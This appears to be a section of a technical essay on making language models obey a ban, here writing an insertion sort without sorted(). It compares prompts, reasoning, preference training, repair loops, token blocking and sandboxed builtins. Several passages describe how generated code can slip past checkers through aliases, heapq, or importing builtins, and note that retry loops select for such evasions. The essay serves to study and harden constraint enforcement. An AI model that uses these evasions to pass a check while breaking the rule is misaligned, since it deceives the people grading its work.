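None of these tests used a ban on a function. The Taboo comparison is also a slightly unfair test of the advice, because the prompt without the forbidden words gave the model nothing in their place. A fairer test would compare "write an insertion sort" with "write an insertion sort; do not use sorted()". Shortening the wording seems to do no harm, since Tang found no loss of compliance when terse tags replaced full sentences.

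Each rewording of the sorting request also changes what it permits. "Write an insertion sort" rules out a merge sort, which the original ban allowed. A list of permitted operations closes loopholes such as `heapq.nsmallest`, but it can easily omit something the code needs. For example, a list limited to loops, comparisons and assignments would forbid the `by_hand` function from the first example, which uses `list`, `range` and `len`. A model can still violate such a list, as GPT-4 did when Hajali and Budvytis supplied it with substitute functions.

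### Reasoning before the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can choose a method, or find a forbidden word in a draft, before it answers. *Don't Say It!* measured the effect of reasoning with 194 Italian Taboo cards. The model had to describe each card's target word in at most 30 words, without using the forbidden words or any word from the same root. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b complied in 97.4% of cases with reasoning and 72.2% without. With reasoning, the share of descriptions that used a forbidden word verbatim fell from 16.0% to 1.0%.

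Some of that gain may come from a repetition penalty, which the researchers applied only in the reasoning runs. The penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Such penalties usually count tokens in the prompt too, and the prompt listed the forbidden words, so the penalty may have suppressed them directly. A run with reasoning but no penalty would show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

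Reasoning also seems to help with code, but the evidence is weaker. Gunnu and colleagues tested a reasoning version and an ordinary version of the open model Granite 3.3 8B. The reasoning version met every constraint in 44.9% of tasks, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary one, and its partial score was 84.4%, compared with 82.4%. They also credit reasoning for o3-mini's large lead over GPT-4o, but those two models differ in many other ways. The gain in Granite may be smaller because checking a program against seven constraints on security, performance and style is much harder than checking a 30-word draft against five forbidden words.

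Reasoning takes time and tokens, and the model failed to produce about 1% of the Taboo descriptions because it used up its 2,048-token budget first. Reasoning is always on in several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so their users already get whatever benefit it brings. For the sorting ban, reasoning should help a model that would otherwise write `sorted()` by default. It may not help much if the model interprets the ban narrowly, because the model can still conclude that `heapq.nsmallest` is allowed.

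### Asking the model to check its work

Anthropic also recommends ending a prompt by asking the model to check its answer against stated criteria. It says this "catches errors reliably, especially for coding and math", but gives no figures. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work unprompted and may check too much if told to.

When the Claude Opus auditor disagreed with the scorer, the auditor was usually more lenient. Tang concludes from this that models overestimate compliance and that an outside check is necessary.

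Calling the auditor lenient is probably unfair. It passed 96.3% of the checks, while the scorer passed 95.0%, which matches the scorer's tally before Tang corrected its false alarms. Many of the "lenient" verdicts may have been correct. The corrections raised the compliance rate to 96.8%, slightly above the auditor's estimate. The two rates could still be close by coincidence if the auditor missed some real failures and reported others that weren't real.

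The earlier research that the paper summarises supports Tang's conclusion better. In that research, models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. In the sorting example, a model rereading its code would probably catch a plain `return sorted(numbers)`. It is less likely to catch `heapq.nsmallest`, because if it treated the function as allowed while writing, it has no new information when it checks.

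### Training models to avoid what the prompt forbids

A developer can also train a model to follow bans more reliably. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, an early example from February 2024, aimed to produce a chatbot that would avoid any topic named in its instructions, without separate training for each one.

They had a language model write conversations in which a chatbot eventually mentions a forbidden topic. The same model then criticised the final reply and rewrote it without the topic. This produced 162,000 conversations, each with a bad reply and a better one. The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

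$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid c)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid c)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid c)}\right]\right).$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $y^{+}$ is the better, rewritten reply, and $y^{-}$ is the original reply. $\pi_0$ gives the model's probabilities before training, $\pi$ gives its probabilities during training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the rewritten reply gains probability relative to the original. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point.

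The test used topics that didn't appear in training. The table shows how often each model mentioned the topic, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Topic not forbidden | Topic forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

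Before training, the two OpenHermes models practically ignored the ban. Afterwards, they mentioned a topic about half as often when the prompt forbade it, and as often as before when it didn't, so they had learned to respond to the instruction rather than to avoid certain subjects. Among models without this training, only OpenHermes 7B mentioned a topic more often when told to avoid it, and only by three points. GPT-4 mentioned forbidden topics 20 points less often. These results give little support to the paper's claim that naming a topic makes a model more likely to bring it up, or to the advice to avoid naming the forbidden thing.

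Generating the data took about 2,000 hours on A100 chips, plus 20,000 to 30,000 hours of prototyping. Pairs for the sorting ban would be much easier to label, since a checker can distinguish `by_hand` from `with_builtin`. The training set would also need prompts without the ban, where `sorted()` is the better answer, or the model might learn to avoid the function everywhere.

The negation training that Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2026 has a similar aim and made one model much better at changing its answer when a question ruled out the obvious one. Neither method has published results on function bans, and both leave some violations. Even with a 15% failure rate, which was respectable for a chatbot in 2024, a grader who wants no calls to `sorted()` has to check every answer.

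### Checking the code and trying again

In a repair loop, a checker inspects the code, reports any violation to the model and prompts it to try again. The version below uses `find_sort_calls`, the syntax-tree checker from earlier. A fuller version would also handle code that Python can't parse.

```python
def write_sort(ask_model, request, passes_tests, retries=4):
    prompt = request
    for _ in range(1 + retries):
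        code = ask_model(prompt)
        problems = [f"line {line} calls {name}"
                    for line, name in find_sort_calls(code)]
        if not passes_tests(code):
            problems.append("the code fails its tests")
        if not problems:
            return code
        prompt = (request + "\n\nYour last answer:\n" + code
                  + "\n\nFix these problems: " + "; ".join(problems))
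    return None
```

If the first answer is `with_builtin`, the model gets its code back with the message "line 2 calls sorted()". It might switch to `numbers.sort()`, which the checker also catches, and then write a loop. If all five attempts fail, the function returns nothing and a person has to step in. The function therefore never returns code with a call that the checker recognises as forbidden.

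*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, which introduced MultiCodeIF, measured the gains from such a loop. After each failure, the model received the original task, its previous code and the constraint it had missed. These are the shares of tasks in which the code met its constraints:

| Rounds of feedback | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
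| 1 | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 78.6% |

The loop fixed more than half of Claude's failures. But if every attempt had an independent 63% chance of success, five attempts would succeed in 99.3% of tasks, so some tasks must have failed repeatedly. Perhaps those constraints were too hard for the model, or perhaps the checker was wrong and no correct answer could satisfy it. The experiment also lacked a control in which the model tried again without being told what was wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from having more attempts. Nearly all of the benchmark's sample constraints are requirements, so the gains for bans could differ.

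Repairs can also damage working code. In a test from *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model, got one chance to fix insecure or faulty programs using a security analyser's report. On one benchmark, the share of programs that passed the security checks rose from 24.1% to 47.2%, but the share that worked fell from 48.2% to 44.4%. The share that did both rose substantially, from 21.3% to 39.8%. The small drop in working programs is a good reason to rerun the tests after every repair, as the loop above does.

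A less obvious risk is that the loop selects for code that gets past the checker. Suppose each attempt has a chance $h$ of obeying the ban and working, and a chance $e$ of breaking it in a way that the checker misses. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted programs that break the ban is

$$\frac{e}{h+e}.$$

With $e$ at 2% and $h$ at 60%, about 3% of the accepted programs are violations. On a hard task with the same $e$ but an $h of 5%, the share is 29%. Feedback such as "line 2 calls sorted()" could raise $e$ further by steering the model towards `s = sorted` or `heapq.nsmallest`. Repeating the full definition of the ban in each message and adding a run-time trace should both help.

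### Blocking words as the model writes

A program that controls how the model generates text can prevent a forbidden token from ever appearing. It sets the token's score to minus infinity at every step, which gives it a probability of zero, and the other tokens share what is left. If $B$ is the set of blocked tokens, each remaining token $x$ gets the probability

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{1-\sum_{b\in B}p(b)}.$$

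This guarantee applies to tokens, which don't correspond exactly to functions. A model may well write `sorted_list` as the token `sorted` followed by `_list`. Blocking `sorted` then also prevents this harmless variable name and the comment "returns a sorted copy". The model might still be able to write the function's name as `sort` followed by `ed`. Blocking `sort` too would prevent this, but it would also rule out `insertion_sort` as a name for the function the user wants.

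The block stops `s = sorted`, since the model has to write the name to create the alias. But if another file in the project already contains `order = sorted`, the model can import `order` and call it. The block also doesn't stop calls to `heapq.nsmallest`.

In the Taboo experiments, the researchers blocked every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word or its stem. This removed an average of 469 tokens per card from Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000. One card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, a mild Italian exclamation. Because *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") are also everyday words, the block removed 2,171 tokens, including "permitting" and *larghezza* ("width").

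| Model | Prompt only | Tokens blocked | Whole words checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

Blocking tokens eliminated the forbidden words but lowered the score of gpt-oss-20b with reasoning by five points. The descriptions more often gave away the target word, which also counts as a failure. Without reasoning, such leaks rose from 3.1% to 17.5%. The prompt had never told the model to avoid the target word, so when one word was blocked, the model often used another that wasn't forbidden. Using `heapq.nsmallest` would be the equivalent for the sorting ban.

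The last column shows a more precise method. The program lets the model finish each word, then compares that word with the forbidden ones. If it matches, the program returns to the start of the word, blocks the word's first token at that position, and lets the model continue. In code, this would allow `sorted_list` and reject `sorted`, but some work would be repeated.

Changing the model's internal state was much less effective. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into more interpretable features, to find the features linked to the forbidden words. They steered Gemma away from those features without naming the words in the prompt. Only 55.7% of its descriptions complied, and 45% of those in a human evaluation switched into another language.

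A block also comes too late to change how the model has structured the function. Suppose that after `return` a model gives `sorted` a probability of 0.9, `numbers` 0.05 and `heapq` 0.02 (these numbers are invented). Blocking `sorted` raises the other two to 0.5 and 0.2. But the model has already started the function's only line with `return`, so a hand-written loop is no longer a natural continuation. The model might write `return numbers.sort()`, which breaks the ban and returns `None` because it sorts in place. The prompt should also state the ban, so that the model writes a loop from the start.

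### Constraints on the whole program

Constrained decoding generalises token blocking. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and blocks the rest. Anthropic's structured outputs feature, for example, makes an answer follow a given data format. The format can put code in a particular field, but it doesn't control which functions the code calls. A Python grammar alone wouldn't block `sorted` either, because it treats `sorted` as a name like any other. Someone would have to add a rule against that name, and the rule would still miss a helper in another file that calls `sorted()`.

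*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, from May 2026, describes a way to check whole drafts instead. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, so a rough version of the full program exists well before the end. At several points, a security analyser locates any weaknesses in the draft. The system blanks out the tokens responsible, adds more blanks if the fix needs room, and gives the model a hint before it continues.

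On the CWEval benchmark, this raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 12.0% to 34.3%. With only a security reminder added to the prompt, the share was 13.9%. On a second benchmark, LLMSecEval+, the share rose from 14.7% to 24.7%. Generation took only 2% to 6% longer, and the typical correction on CWEval changed 12 tokens, compared with 113 when DeepSeek-Coder, an ordinary model, rewrote its program after feedback. After one retry, DeepSeek-Coder did slightly better, with 39.8% on CWEval and 26.0% on LLMSecEval+, but it was a stronger model to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

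The main experiments cover security rules and working code, not bans on named functions. For the sorting request, the syntax-tree checker could serve as the analyser, blanking out `sorted(numbers)` to make room for a loop. Nine lines would have to replace one, which is a bigger change than most security fixes. The method also doesn't guarantee compliance, since about a fifth of the finished programs on LLMSecEval+ still failed the security checks.

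### Removing the function

The strongest option is to make the forbidden function unavailable when the code runs. Python lets a program run other code with its own set of built-ins:

```python
import builtins

allowed = dict(vars(builtins))
del allowed["sorted"]
space = {"__builtins__": allowed}

exec("def f(xs): return sorted(xs)", space)
exec("def g(xs): xs.sort(); return xs", space)

print(space["g"]([5, 2, 3, 1]))    # [1, 2, 3, 5]
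print(space["f"]([5, 2, 3, 1]))    # NameError: name 'sorted' is not defined
```

The call to `sorted()` now crashes, so an ordinary unit test can detect the violation. The alias `s = sorted` fails too, but the variable `sorted_list` and the comment `# no sorted() here` don't cause errors. An agent that runs its own code would get the error and could switch to a loop without any special feedback.

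The function `g` still works because `sort` is a method of the list type, not a built-in name, and Python doesn't let a program delete methods from its built-in types. If the code is given a special list without the method, it can copy the items into an ordinary list, as `by_hand` does. A syntax-tree check for `.sort` can catch most uses of the method.

The code can also get around the removal by running `import builtins` and calling `builtins.sorted`, or by importing `heapq`, which keeps its own access to the full set of built-ins. Deleting `sorted` from the real `builtins` module would stop both, but it would also break any library that sorts something internally. Like a run-time trace, removal affects only the lines that the tests execute. A model writing homework is unlikely to use these workarounds by accident, so removal plus a check for `.sort` is probably enough for the classroom,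 though not for running hostile code safely.

For a coding agent, the equivalent is to withhold a tool, as Lin and colleagues did when they disabled Claude Code's test commands. In its guide, Anthropic recommends that agents that must never make payments get a tool that can request a payment but none that can move money. Anthropic also offers a paragraph of rules about payments, but warns that the paragraph "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything".
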